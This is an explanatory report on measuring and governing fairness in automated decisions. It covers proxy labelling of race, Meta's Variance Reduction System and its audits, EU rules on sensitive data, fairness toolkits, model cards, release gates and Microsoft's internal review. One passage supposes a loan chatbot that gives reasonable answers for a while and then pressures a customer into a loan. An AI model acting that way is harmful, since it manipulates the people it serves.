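Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two groups. Of the people with a certain surname, 40% are Black and 60% are white. A certain ZIP code is home to 0.02% of the country's Black population and 0.005% of its white population. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.4 × 0.0002 = 0.00008 and 0.6 × 0.00005 = 0.00003, so a person with this surname and ZIP code has an 8/11, or 73%, chance of being Black. If the bank labels everyone whose probability for some group exceeds 50%, it will label all such people Black and be wrong about 27% of them. A higher threshold produces fewer mistakes but leaves more people without a label.

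When a proxy mislabels people's groups in ways unrelated to the outcome, the gap between groups looks smaller than it is. Suppose a bank approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B, the groups are the same size, and the proxy mislabels 20% of the people in each. The people labelled A are then 80% A and 20% B, so their approval rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%. The rate for those labelled B is 52%, so the measured gap is 6 points instead of 10. If the bank knows the error rate, it can divide the measured gap by 0.6 to estimate the true gap, but this also makes the random error in the estimate two-thirds larger.

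However, the method's mistakes are often related to the outcome. It is more likely to label a Black applicant white if the applicant lives in a mostly white suburb. The applicants it labels Black therefore come disproportionately from segregated areas, which are often poorer, so their approval rate may be lower than that of Black applicants as a whole. The measured gap could then be too large, so the bank can't assume that a proxy always understates discrimination.

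The bank could avoid the threshold by counting each person as 73% Black and 27% white. But this understates the gap if the bank treats Black and white applicants with the same surname and ZIP code differently, which is something it wants to detect. Surnames and addresses also don't help much in estimating disability.

### Combining two incomplete datasets

Ramineni and colleagues propose a way to measure fairness without labelling individuals. In their example, a bank knows its applicants' savings and occupations, and the census records occupation and ethnicity. The method finds combinations of savings, occupation and ethnicity that fit both datasets, calculates the fairness metric for each, and reports the lowest, highest and average values.

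Suppose 100 nurses apply and the bank approves 90 of them. The census suggests that 20 of the 100 belong to a minority. If all ten refused nurses are from the minority, its approval rate is 50% and everyone else's is 100%. If none of them are, its approval rate is 100% and everyone else's is 87.5%. The gap therefore lies between 50 points against the minority and 12.5 points in its favour, so the bank can't tell which group it approves more often.

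In 25,000 simulated tests, the true value always lay within the bounds. Ramineni and colleagues also consider the average of the possible values a reasonably accurate estimate in most cases. When this average was used to estimate the gap between approval rates, its errors nearly cancelled out across all the tests, but the errors in individual tests had a spread of about 15 percentage points, which is larger than many gaps a bank would want to find. The simulations used only three yes-or-no variables, and the computing required grows exponentially with the number of variables. A bank would also have to assume that nurses who apply for its loans resemble nurses in the census.

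### Computing totals without seeing the answers

Privacy-preserving computation lets the bank use applicants' answers without reading them. In one version, members of a group answer 1 and everyone else answers 0. An applicant's phone splits the answer into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, such as 4,817 and −4,816, and sends each to a separate organisation. The bank tells both organisations which applicants it approved. Each organisation adds up its numbers for those applicants, and the sum of the two totals is the number of approved people in the group.

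This protects the answers only if the two organisations don't share their numbers. The bank must also not ask for totals that cover very few people, since a total for one person is that person's answer. Adding noise, as differential privacy does, reduces this risk but makes the results even less precise. The bank still has no data on people who declined to answer. And when it finds a gap, its engineers can't examine individual cases to find the cause.

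### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta has combined self-reported data and BISG with added noise in a system for housing ads, under the supervision of a US court. The case began in August 2018, when an official at the US housing department filed a complaint about the company's ads. The Department of Justice sued on June 21, 2022, alleging that Meta's targeting tools and its delivery algorithms discriminated by race, sex and other traits. An advertiser can choose a neutral audience and still reach mostly one group if the delivery algorithm predicts that members of that group are more likely to click.

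Meta denied wrongdoing and settled. It paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act at the time, according to the US Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* It also stopped using a tool that helped housing advertisers expand their audiences, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS). The company said in *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness* (2022) that it would withdraw the audience tool for job and credit ads too.

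VRS compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it, giving more weight to those who see more ads. The "variance" in its name is half the sum of the differences between the groups' shares:

Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − actual share|

If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but men get only 40% of an ad's views, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. Meta gets users' sex from their profiles. It doesn't record their race, so it estimates race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) with a 50% threshold. It adds noise to the totals to protect privacy.

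The system then changes who sees the ad by adjusting bids. Ads compete in an auction for each view, and an ad's total score is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the user's estimated chance of responding, plus a quality score. VRS multiplies the bid by a factor that makes the ad more or less likely to win. The software that chooses whether to raise or lower the bid receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest noisy measurement of variance, but not the user's race or sex. It has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to bring the audience closer to the target.

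The settlement's targets specify what share of housing ads must stay within 5% or 10% variance. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked the results for the first period, January to April 2023, in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023). It did so again for May to August 2024 in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by which time the targets were higher. Meta met them all. For ads with more than 1,000 views, the figures were:

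| Share of ads within the limit | Target, early 2023 | Result, early 2023 | Target, mid-2024 | Result, mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% variance | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% variance | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% variance | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% variance | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

These results depend heavily on how Meta measures race. For its first report, Guidehouse generated artificial users and ads and calculated the ads' variance in several ways. With no added noise and a 50% BISG threshold, 96.0% of the ads were within 10% variance. With a 60% threshold, only 59.5% were, although Guidehouse cites literature that treats any threshold from 50% to 60% as good practice. Because of the noise, one ad's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% when Meta processed the same data 30 times. On average the noise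 made Meta's results look worse, so it probably didn't help the company pass.

BISG also seems to miss many Black people. It labelled only 703 of the 9,997 artificial users as Black, or 7%, although Guidehouse designed them to represent the US population in the 2010 census, which was more than 12% Black. It probably labelled many of the Black users it missed as white. Guidehouse cites a 2018 paper by Chen and colleagues, who found that assigning people to their most likely group gives too much weight to the largest group.

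### What critics found when they bought ads

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, with the Justice Department's consent, and pays for its work. Guidehouse recalculates the results from totals that Meta supplies and has no access to the company's internal data. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta’s Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system independently by buying ads.

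Imana and colleagues first identified gaps in the settlement's terms. Because the targets count views, not people, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have zero variance. The targets also give every ad the same weight, however many people see it. The settlement allows up to 19% of large ads to exceed 10% variance by estimated race. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all views, so Meta could in theory meet the target while leaving most views uncorrected. The researchers don't show that Meta did this.

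Imana and colleagues then ran 36 pairs of ads for products such as golf and insurance. In each pair, they falsely labelled one ad as a housing ad, which switched VRS on. In the 18 pairs that tested race, variance was always above 10% without VRS and always below 10% with it. They could not see Meta's target audience mix, so they estimated it from the average of the VRS ads, which makes those ads look closer to the target than they may have been. But the effect also appeared in the raw figures for a hair-product ad, whose audience was 60–65% Black without VRS and 43–44% Black with it.

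For a fixed budget, ads with VRS reached a more balanced audience but 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%. Imana and colleagues found that splitting an ad's budget instead reached more people in every group than VRS did and cost less, so the loss of reach does not seem inevitable. Their ads cost only $20 each, and the paired ads went to different audiences, so the exact percentages may not hold for large campaigns.

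Meta also applies VRS to job and credit ads, which the settlement doesn't cover. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, its audience was 55–60% Black, much closer to the result without VRS. They tested one ad on three audiences, but the results suggest that Meta corrects less where no court has set a target.

Court oversight of the settlement ran until June 27, 2026, under the terms the US Department of Justice announced in 2023. The Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists no reports covering any period after mid-2024. Meta still had a special category for housing ads in September 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company web pages. That category also restricts how advertisers choose their audiences, so its continued existence doesn't show that VRS is still adjusting ad delivery.

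### Permission to use sensitive data in the EU

Before 2026, the EU AI Act let only providers of high-risk AI systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, and only where strictly necessary. A provider is an organisation that supplies an AI system, and a deployer is one that uses it on or for people. Credit scoring is high-risk, so the rule covered a bank that built its own loan model, as a provider, but not a bank that bought one, as a deployer. The rule also excluded systems that were not high-risk, although these can discriminate too (Michael and Kostekoglou, 2026).

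The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, replaces this rule. The European Commission proposed extending the permission to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, under conditions listed in PwC's *EU's Digital Omnibus offers AI regulatory relief, but questions remain*. A bank would have to show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, restrict re-use of the data, secure it, keep it from other parties, delete it after correcting the bias, and document why it was needed. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping the words "strictly necessary", the National Law Review reported.

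Parliament approved the changes to the AI Act in June 2026, and the Council gave final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Under the new Article 4a, the use of data on sensitive traits must be strictly necessary, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The article gives a company a legal basis for using this data, but a bank still has to persuade applicants to provide it or else infer it.

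A separate proposal would change the GDPR to add an exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* distinguishes this proposed exception from Article 4a, which concerns the deliberate use of sensitive data to counter bias. Member states agreed their position on the data package only in October 2026, as Tomas Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), so a bank can't yet rely on the exception.

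### Whether to collect the data at all

Some people object to collecting data on sensitive traits even when it is legal. A bank that records its customers' religion or ethnicity might be tempted to use ethnicity in its marketing. The records can also leak, and a later management or government can use them for something else. Dutch population registers recorded religion for administrative reasons before the Second World War, and the German occupiers used them to find Jews. People who already face heavy surveillance have the most to lose, and they are often the people the fairness test is meant to help.

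One reply is that a company can discriminate without recording anyone's race, because a model can pick up much the same information from postcodes and shopping habits. Leaving race out of the records then mainly makes the discrimination harder to prove. Inferring race from such proxies is not clearly less intrusive than recording it, since it assigns people a race without asking them.

The bank also doesn't need everyone's data. If the error rate is around 10%, 900 creditworthy respondents per group are enough to estimate it with a standard error of 1 percentage point. A bank with a million customers could therefore ask only a sample of them, have an outside body hold the answers, and have the answers deleted after the test. This greatly reduces the harm from a leak, though sampling works less well for a minority with only a few hundred customers at the bank.

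Crude categories are harder to deal with. VRS has four racial groups, one of which is "Other", so it would not detect an ad that reached too many Asian users and too few Native Americans. Its calculation for sex leaves out users who report neither male nor female. Letting people describe themselves in more detail would be more accurate and more respectful, but it would create smaller groups, and with 100 people in a group the bank's standard error would again be 3 points. For a very small group, interviews with members or a close review of their complaints may reveal more than a metric would.

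The case for collecting limited data on sensitive traits seems strong for loans, jobs and housing, because a wrong decision can do serious harm and the person affected rarely sees how others fared. The case is much weaker for a film recommender, where leaked data on users' religions could do more harm than the bias it was collected to measure.

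## Tools, documentation and automated checks in engineering work

Once a bank has a testable requirement and some data on sensitive traits, it has to run the test and repeat it every time the model changes. Engineers use toolkits, which are software packages that compute fairness metrics, generate explanations or reduce measured bias. They also document what a model is for, and some teams write rules that automatically stop a release when a test fails.

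### Fairness toolkits

Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360 are well-known fairness toolkits, both free packages for the programming language Python. An engineer gives the toolkit three columns of data, with one row per applicant: the model's decision, whether the applicant repaid, and the applicant's group. The toolkit calculates each metric for each group and the gaps between groups. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 applicants, it would show gaps of 30 percentage points in approval rates and 15 points in false-positive rates, and no gap in true-positive rates or precision.

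An engineer could calculate all of this in a spreadsheet. The toolkits save more work when the bank wants to narrow a gap. AIF360, for example, includes a method known as reweighing, which changes how much each past applicant counts in training:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

In the example, half of the 2,000 applicants are in group B, 35% of all applicants would repay, and 10% are group B applicants who would repay. Each group B applicant who would repay gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.35 / 0.10 = 1.75, while each group A applicant who would repay gets 0.7. In the weighted data, 35% of each group repays, so a model trained on it is less likely to favour traits associated with group A.

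However, the true repayment rates are still 50% and 20%. A model trained on the weighted data tends to overestimate repayment in group B and underestimate it in group A, so the gap in approval rates shrinks but a gap in precision appears. An engineer without a written requirement has to guess which gap matters to the bank.

Other methods limit a chosen gap between groups during training or set a separate cut-off for each group afterwards. Separate cut-offs are simple, but they make an applicant's race part of the decision, which fair-lending law may forbid.

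### Explaining a single score

A refused applicant may want to know why, but a complex model produces only a score. SHAP and LIME are two common methods for explaining that score. An engineer supplies the model, the applicant's data and data from a sample of other applicants, and the method estimates how much each field, such as income, raised or lowered the score.

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Let v(S) be the model's average prediction when the fields in S have this applicant's values and the other fields take values from the sample. The contribution of field i is then:

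φ(i) = average of v(S and i) − v(S) over every order of adding the fields

where S contains the fields that come before i.

Suppose the model predicts a 70% chance of repayment on average, but 30% for an applicant with a low income and a missed payment. With only the income fixed, the average prediction is 60%, and with only the missed payment fixed, it is 50%. Low income therefore takes off 10 points if it is fixed first and 20 if it is fixed second, an average of 15. The missed payment takes off 20 or 30, an average of 25. The two averages add up to the full 40-point drop. A model with 30 fields has more than a billion combinations, so the software usually samples them or takes shortcuts.

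LIME explains a model's score for an application by creating many slightly altered copies of the application and collecting the model's score for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation, and they hold only for applications like this one. They can change if the engineer defines "close" differently or the software draws new random copies.

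Both methods describe how the model behaves, which may differ from how lending works. Their results also aren't direct advice. The applicant in the example can't conclude that a clean payment record would have added 25 points, because hiding the missed payment from the model would already have raised the prediction by 30.

### Model cards and data cards

A model card is a short document stating what a model is for, how it was tested and where it fails. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results by group, ethical considerations, and caveats. A data card is a similar document for a dataset, describing where the records came from, how people collected and labelled them, and which uses they suit.

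The people who built the model supply the information, and other teams use the card to decide whether the model suits their purpose. If the bank's mortgage department wants to use the personal-loan model, it should be able to see from the card that nobody has tested the model on mortgages.

*Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) checked 132 model documents for 22 kinds of information to see what model cards contain in practice. Fifty came from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 28 from companies and 54 from the code-sharing site GitHub. Thirty of the GitHub documents did not claim to be model cards and served as a comparison.

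Eighteen of the 22 kinds of information appeared in fewer than half of the documents. Only 32% stated what the model should not be used for, and 35% discussed bias or ethics. Fewer than 10% described how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem or gave measurements to support the discussion. Hugging Face calls every model's description a "model card" and offers training in writing these cards, but only one of its 50 cards discussed ethics or bias. The most popular models there were no better documented than the others.

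The audit recorded only whether information was present, so its results probably make many of the cards look better than they are. Bhat and colleagues also did not count information in linked research papers, though a bank's product manager would be unlikely to look for it there. Some cards are good. Nvidia's card for a system that detects people in images, for example, includes a warning that the system may miss anyone who takes up less than 10 by 10 pixels or is more than 20% hidden.

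### One model update at a release gate

A release gate is a point in development that a system may pass only if it meets set conditions. With policy-as-code, engineers write those conditions as rules that software can check automatically. The software compares a file of facts about the new model against the rules, then passes or blocks the model and records the reasons.

Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, describe several designs for such gates. MLOps is the engineering practice of releasing, running and updating machine-learning systems. Suppose the bank retrains its loan model on last year's loans and submits it as version 14. A typical gate would work like this:

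1. The automated pipeline trains the model and stores a digital fingerprint of the data, code and settings. If anyone later alters one of these files, its fingerprint will no longer match.
2. The pipeline tests version 14 on old loans. For each ethnic group with at least 10,000 borrowers whom the model would have approved, it writes their default rate to a results file.
3. A policy engine, such as the free program Open Policy Agent, compares this file with the bank's rules. One rule blocks the release if any two groups' default rates differ by more than two percentage points. The rates are 4.1%, 5.0% and 6.4%, a gap of 2.3 points, so the engine blocks version 14 and names the rule.
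4. A data scientist discovers that a new field, the length of time at the current address, is often blank for one group. After a correction the gap is 1.6 points. The engine checks every rule again and blocks the release a second time, because the model card still lists the training data for version 13.
5. The data scientist updates the card. Version 14 passes and goes to the person who must sign off on it. The engine stores the results with the fingerprints, so an auditor can later see which checks this exact model passed.

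The gate must also block a model when evidence is missing. A rule that stops a release when the gap exceeds two points does nothing if nobody has measured the gap, so a bank without data on ethnicity could pass every time. Butt and colleagues, whose design Nirujan and colleagues review, therefore make the gate "fail closed", which keeps a model without the required evidence out of production. In Eraganeni's design, high-risk models go through fairness tests and human approval, while low-risk models take a shorter route. A bank could then apply strict rules to its loan model without delaying every change to the software that sorts its post.

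Passing a gate does not show that two points is the right limit. A gate can check that a model card has an ethics section, but a team could satisfy that rule with one sentence of no substance. Automation usefully makes a requirement harder to skip by accident or under deadline pressure, but the requirement still has to be a good one.

### How far engineers have adopted the tools

Before 2022, few practitioners knew of fairness toolkits. Deng and colleagues report that participants in early studies often first saw one when a researcher showed it to them. In studies since 2023, many participants already use toolkits to audit products, and some adapt them. Habiba and colleagues (2025), for instance, found practitioners customising SHAP and LIME explanations to show the features their customers and managers care about.

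Other evidence suggests this progress is uneven. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews held in mid-2024 with 22 people on four AI projects at a South American software company with 1,200 employees. The projects included facial recognition and a sign-language translator. Staff mostly improvised their fairness tests and lacked time, suitable metrics and specialised tools. The study covers only one company, though a large and established one whose clients include financial firms.

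Interviews can also make adoption look better than it is, since people who agree to discuss responsible AI are likely to know more about it than their colleagues. Code provides a different kind of evidence. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, studied 85 open-source projects on GitHub that use at least one of 20 RAI libraries. They counted each place where the code calls on a library:

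| Principle | Calls to libraries | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 5,120 | 26 |
| Transparency and explainability | 439 | 47 |
| Fairness | 118 | 14 |
| Security and safety | 55 | 3 |

Privacy tools account for 89% of the library calls, but more projects use explanation tools. The number of calls depends partly on how a library works, so the number of projects is probably a better guide to what developers care about. Fairness ranks third on both measures. Of the projects, 94% address only one principle.

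Foalem and colleagues also examined what these projects' software logs, or records as it runs. In a sample of 340 logging statements, 48 recorded training settings, 17 recorded performance such as accuracy, and 15 recorded the model's internal weights. Another 249 contained no metric, and 11 were unclear. None recorded a fairness metric or a privacy value such as epsilon. If 1% of all the logging statements had done so, a sample of this size would have missed all of them only about 3% of the time.

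One reason is that only 14 of the projects used fairness libraries, so most had no fairness results to log. Developers may also have put results in a separate report. But a bank with logs like these could not tell an auditor how large the gap between groups was in an earlier version of its model unless it still had that version and its test data. In the researchers' survey, one developer said their logging did not support responsible AI "because the top-down commitment is missing". Only 22 of the 2,735 people they emailed replied.

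A second study of code, *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?* (Zampetti, Stocchetti and colleagues, 2026), looked at eight popular MLOps tools. It found 447 projects using Weights & Biases and 400 using MLflow, tools that mainly record the settings and results of each training run. Only 23 used Evidently AI and five used Deepchecks, both of which test data and models for problems such as drift, a change after release in a system's inputs or in how they relate to outcomes. Across all eight tools, 24 projects ran any of them in their automated workflows on GitHub, where a release gate would normally be.

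Nirujan and colleagues analysed 969 projects, though they describe the study as an analysis of 53,925 repositories. The larger number is the total before filtering and includes tutorials, exercises and projects that hardly anyone uses. Filtering reduced Evidently AI from 3,936 repositories to 33, a much sharper drop than for Weights & Biases, which fell from 5,692 to 688. Many people may be trying out drift monitoring in courses or small projects without using it in established ones.

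Effort probably explains some of the difference. A developer can start tracking experiments with MLflow by adding a few lines of code and benefits the same day. Drift monitoring needs a steady flow of new data, which many open-source projects lack because nobody runs them as a live service. The figures are therefore weak evidence about banks, which run live models but keep their code private.

These two studies supply much of the evidence on everyday practice in Nirujan and colleagues' review of 44 studies. The reviewers searched six databases, found 2,590 records and kept 29 studies. They added 11 by following citations and four by checking the programmes of ten conferences and workshops held in 2026. Each study had to offer a working method or tool for responsible AI in the life cycle of a machine-learning system, so the review leaves out papers that only discuss principles.

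Choosing which papers to include in the review took a lot of judgement. When two of the researchers independently assessed 455 full papers for inclusion, their agreement score was 0.28, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their differences by discussion, but another team could easily have chosen a different set. The review is a good guide to the kinds of mechanism that exist, but a less reliable measure of how common each kind is. Researchers have tried most of these kinds only as prototypes or in limited tests.

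### How people misuse the tools

Using a toolkit doesn't guarantee a sound test. Deng and colleagues describe a study by Balayn and colleagues (2023) in which many practitioners ran all the fairness metrics a toolkit offered without understanding them, then used selected metrics to argue that a model was fair. The bank, for example, could present only the two metrics that show no gap. Choosing the metric before seeing the results prevents this, and a release gate with a fixed rule makes the choice harder to change unnoticed.

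Other practitioners try to remove bias by deleting the sensitive attribute. In a 2022 study led by Deng, participants who considered sex a sensitive feature dropped it from the data or ignored it. As discussed earlier, a model can infer much of the same information from other fields, and without group labels the bank can't check whether the deletion worked. Even so, in the audit by Bhat and colleagues, one company's model card discussed ethical risk only by noting the absence of demographic data.

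People also trust explanation charts too much. Kaur and colleagues (2020) watched data scientists use interpretability tools and found that they relied on charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away suspicious model behaviour. Suppose the bank's system stores a blank income as £999,999. A chart would then show very high incomes lowering the score, because people who leave the field blank repay less often. A data scientist who trusts the chart may decide that rich people borrow recklessly, when the pattern comes from a mistake in the data.

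According to Deng and colleagues, studies from 2023 to 2025 found the same over-trust, so growing use of the tools has not ended it. Most of this research involves small groups, and it shows that misuse happens but not how often.

Lack of training is a major reason responsible-AI principles are hard to put into practice. Interview studies from 2021 to 2025 found that people who wanted to use fairness toolkits often did not know the difference between disparate impact, which compares approval rates, and equal opportunity, which compares true-positive rates. Toolkits could help by explaining when each metric is appropriate, as several of the studies recommend.

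### Why documents fall out of date

Engineers usually notice quickly when a change breaks their code, because the program crashes or a test fails, but there is no such signal when a statement in a model card becomes false. If a data scientist removes a field or retrains the model on newer loans, the card stays the same until someone remembers to edit it. The card is often in a separate file, and its author may not be the person who changed the code. Nirujan and colleagues call this mismatch code–document drift. It matters most in the parts of a card about risks, because another team may rely on a limit or safeguard that no longer applies.

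Bhat and colleagues built a tool, DocML, to keep the model card next to the code. It works inside JupyterLab, an editor where data scientists write code and notes in a single document called a notebook. A panel beside the notebook lists the card's sections, with a short description of each and links to good examples. The card's text is in the notebook, with links to the code it describes. DocML warns users if a section is still empty when they export the card.

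The researchers tested DocML with 16 data scientists, half of whom worked without it. All 16 had heard about model cards beforehand. Each received a notebook and a poor model card, chose between two models, built a third, and updated the documentation. Three of the eight people with DocML added ethical considerations, such as the model's use of race, and none of the others did. This is encouraging but could be luck. If DocML had no effect and three of the 16 would have written about ethics anyway, there would be a one in ten chance that all three were in the DocML group.

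DocML did not help people find errors. The researchers planted three mismatches between the card and the code in each person's materials, or 24 per group. The DocML group fixed nine and the other group ten. DocML seemed to work better at preventing new mismatches. In the first task, six of the eight people without it changed the card but left contradictory notes in the notebook, compared with two of the eight who had it. The sessions lasted about an hour, so the study didn't test whether people would still pay attention to the prompts after months of use.

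A release gate could also refuse a card whose fingerprint belongs to an older model. Someone would then have to open the card, but they could change only the version number.

### Tools that start too late

Deng and colleagues find that most tools evaluate a model's outputs and give little help with earlier stages, such as choosing the problem or labelling and exploring the data. One likely reason is that outputs come in a standard form. Every classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) produces decisions that fit in one column of a table, so the same toolkit can serve a bank, a hospital and an employer. Teams decide in meetings what to predict, often before there is any data to analyse. Companies also send much of their labelling to outside firms, whose workers have few ways to report a problem with their instructions.

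Testing a model's outputs does not check the choices made earlier. At the car-finance company described above, a toolkit would have treated the credit-score cut-off as correct and measured only how evenly the model's errors were spread around it.

The 44 studies reviewed by Nirujan and colleagues have a similar imbalance. In their breakdown by stage, deployment comes up 34 times and data labelling once. Their search terms included "deployment" and "monitoring", which exaggerates the difference, and they also found some tools for earlier stages. E-FAIR-DB, for example, searches a table of data for suspicious links between a protected trait and an outcome such as loan approval, so that engineers can investigate before they train a model, but it can't show whether a bank has chosen the right outcome to predict.

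Tools built for classifiers also work poorly on generative systems. The standard metrics require a decision or outcome, and a chatbot produces neither. Testing its answers one at a time can also miss problems, since it might give reasonable answers for ten minutes and then pressure a customer into a loan. In the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners ask for tools that assess whole dialogues, including tone and emotional manipulation.

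A chatbot can also answer the same question differently each time. Suppose it misstates a loan's fee in 2% of its answers. A gate that asks about the fee once will pass the chatbot 98% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once, the bank would have to ask the question 149 times:

1 − 0.98^149 ≈ 0.95

The bank would then have to do the same for every other question that matters. If another language model grades the answers, it adds its own instability. Bena and colleagues, whose work is covered in the review by Nirujan and colleagues, found that such a grader can give a different grade when only the order of the examples in its instructions changes. A supplier may also update the grader without the bank's involvement. An unchanged chatbot could therefore pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday, so the bank needs to record the grader's version and retest the grader too.

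### Checklists and tools that fit the work

Teams are more likely to use a tool that fits their product and routine. Around 2020, practitioners rarely made fairness checklists part of their daily work. Deng and colleagues report that by 2024 Madaio and colleagues were observing data scientists and product managers who rewrote checklist items for their own products and built them into the tools they already used. A bank's team, for example, might replace "consider affected groups" with "compare refusal rates for applicants paid weekly and monthly". In another study, practitioners said Google's *People + AI Guidebook* helped them notice risks to customers that they had previously overlooked.

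Such tailoring is still uncommon in research. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 19 proposed something designed for a particular application, field or stage of work. One of these, *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), describes a tool of the same name, designed with ten people at Google who build prototypes with language models. Six of the ten had no expertise in responsible AI, and none of those six usually thought about possible harms when writing prompts, the instructions given to a language model.

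Farsight avoids both weaknesses described above because it is made for generative systems and works before there is a finished product to test. It appears beside the window where someone writes a prompt and shows the most similar news reports from a database of AI incidents. A language model then suggests ways people might use the product, who could be affected and what might go wrong. The person writing the prompt can edit these suggestions in a branching diagram. For a loan chatbot, the diagram might lead from "customers compare loans" to "people with poor English" to "misunderstand the penalty for late payment".

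The team tested Farsight with 42 people at one large technology company, who listed possible harms of a simple AI product before and after trying one of three aids. Those who used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms on their own afterwards, and those who used a simpler version without the diagram listed 3.0 more. People who read an existing written guide showed almost no change. Seven raters scored the additional harms as no more likely or severe on average, but they agreed so little that their scores are a poor measure of quality.

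Participants also preferred Farsight to the guide and found it easier to use, which suggests that people would use such a tool if their company provided it. But Wang and colleagues tested it only in single sessions and did not observe participants in their normal work afterwards, so the evidence of real use is stronger for the customised checklists.

Some participants began to think about safeguards, such as letting people appeal if a filter removed their posts. One said they would reconsider whether the feature was worth building. Others felt anxious after seeing a long list of harms with no advice on preventing them. The team later added links to safety guidance, which appear when a user exports the list.

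## Internal review and the decision to release

An automated release gate checks a system only against the rules someone has written. It can't decide whether a bank should give debt advice through a chatbot at all, or whether a known weakness is acceptable. Large companies usually leave such questions to an internal review, in which people who did not build the system examine it before release, then approve it, attach conditions or send it back.

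### From the intake form to the signature

Suppose the bank has built a chatbot for customers who have fallen behind on their loans. The product manager fills in an intake form about what the chatbot does, who will use it and what data it receives. The answers place it in a high risk tier, so the team has to write an impact assessment, which describes whom the chatbot could help and whom it could harm.

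Specialists in law, security and fairness then question the product team and run their own tests. They may set conditions, such as passing the conversation to a person when a customer mentions self-harm. If the team thinks a condition is unreasonable, it can appeal to someone above the reviewers. A senior manager signs off on the release.

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook that turns the company's principles into requirements, dates from 2019. The company revised it in 2022 and has now rebuilt it, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). The new version has core requirements for every AI model, platform or application, and scenario requirements that apply only in certain cases, such as AI agents or emotionally sensitive conversations. This structure lets the company add a scenario requirement without rewriting the rest.

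At intake, Microsoft's employees answer a few factual questions, and software shows them which requirements apply. Factual questions suit non-experts. For example, a product manager can reliably say whether a chatbot remembers customers between conversations, but may not know whether that makes it high-risk.

Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission distinguishes restricted uses, which are subject to specific limits, from sensitive uses, which teams must report to the company's Office of Responsible AI. A use is sensitive if foreseeable use or misuse could lead to any of the following:

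- A consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that decides who gets health care first.
- Significant physical or psychological injury, as with safety alerts in a factory.
- A restriction of human rights, as with cameras that could deter people from assembling in public.

The debt chatbot would probably meet the first test and perhaps the second.

Teams filling in Microsoft's impact assessment template explain how the system would solve the problem for each intended use, then list possible benefits and harms for each group of people involved. The explanation can expose a flaw that no fairness metric would catch. Microsoft (2022) decided to examine every system that is supposed to infer people's emotions, and to check early on whether it does. That year the company also announced it would retire the emotion-recognition features of its face-analysis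 service. Microsoft's 2022 Standard also required teams to check at least once a year whether an existing system had become a sensitive use.

Microsoft's training example *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* follows three face-recognition projects through an older version of the specialist review. A "Responsible AI Champ", an employee with extra training who supports other teams, gathered the facts and looked for past decisions on similar cases. All three projects then went to a working group of experts. Above that group were a company-wide committee and then the senior leadership, who decided novel, high-impact cases. Looking for precedents saves time and makes decisions more consistent, but it can also lead reviewers to repeat an old mistake.

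A team that wants to appeal can use the same escalation process. An employee who thinks a release is unsafe needs a different way to raise the concern, because the more senior people in that process may be the ones who want to launch. Microsoft says it has updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI.

### What Microsoft reports about its cases

Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team received more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026, out of about 1,900 since 2019. That is about double the earlier average of roughly 240 a year, though the increase over the previous year would be smaller if the caseload was already rising. More than 30% of the recent cases involved AI agents or systems with similar autonomy. Nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in health care and life sciences. Over the same year, employees submitted nearly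 2,500 generative AI products and features for review before release.

Microsoft does not say how many cases ended in refusal, changes or delay, so these totals measure the amount of review but not its effect. The company has said in general terms that review sometimes stops a project. In 2023 it reported that it had declined to build and deploy certain AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

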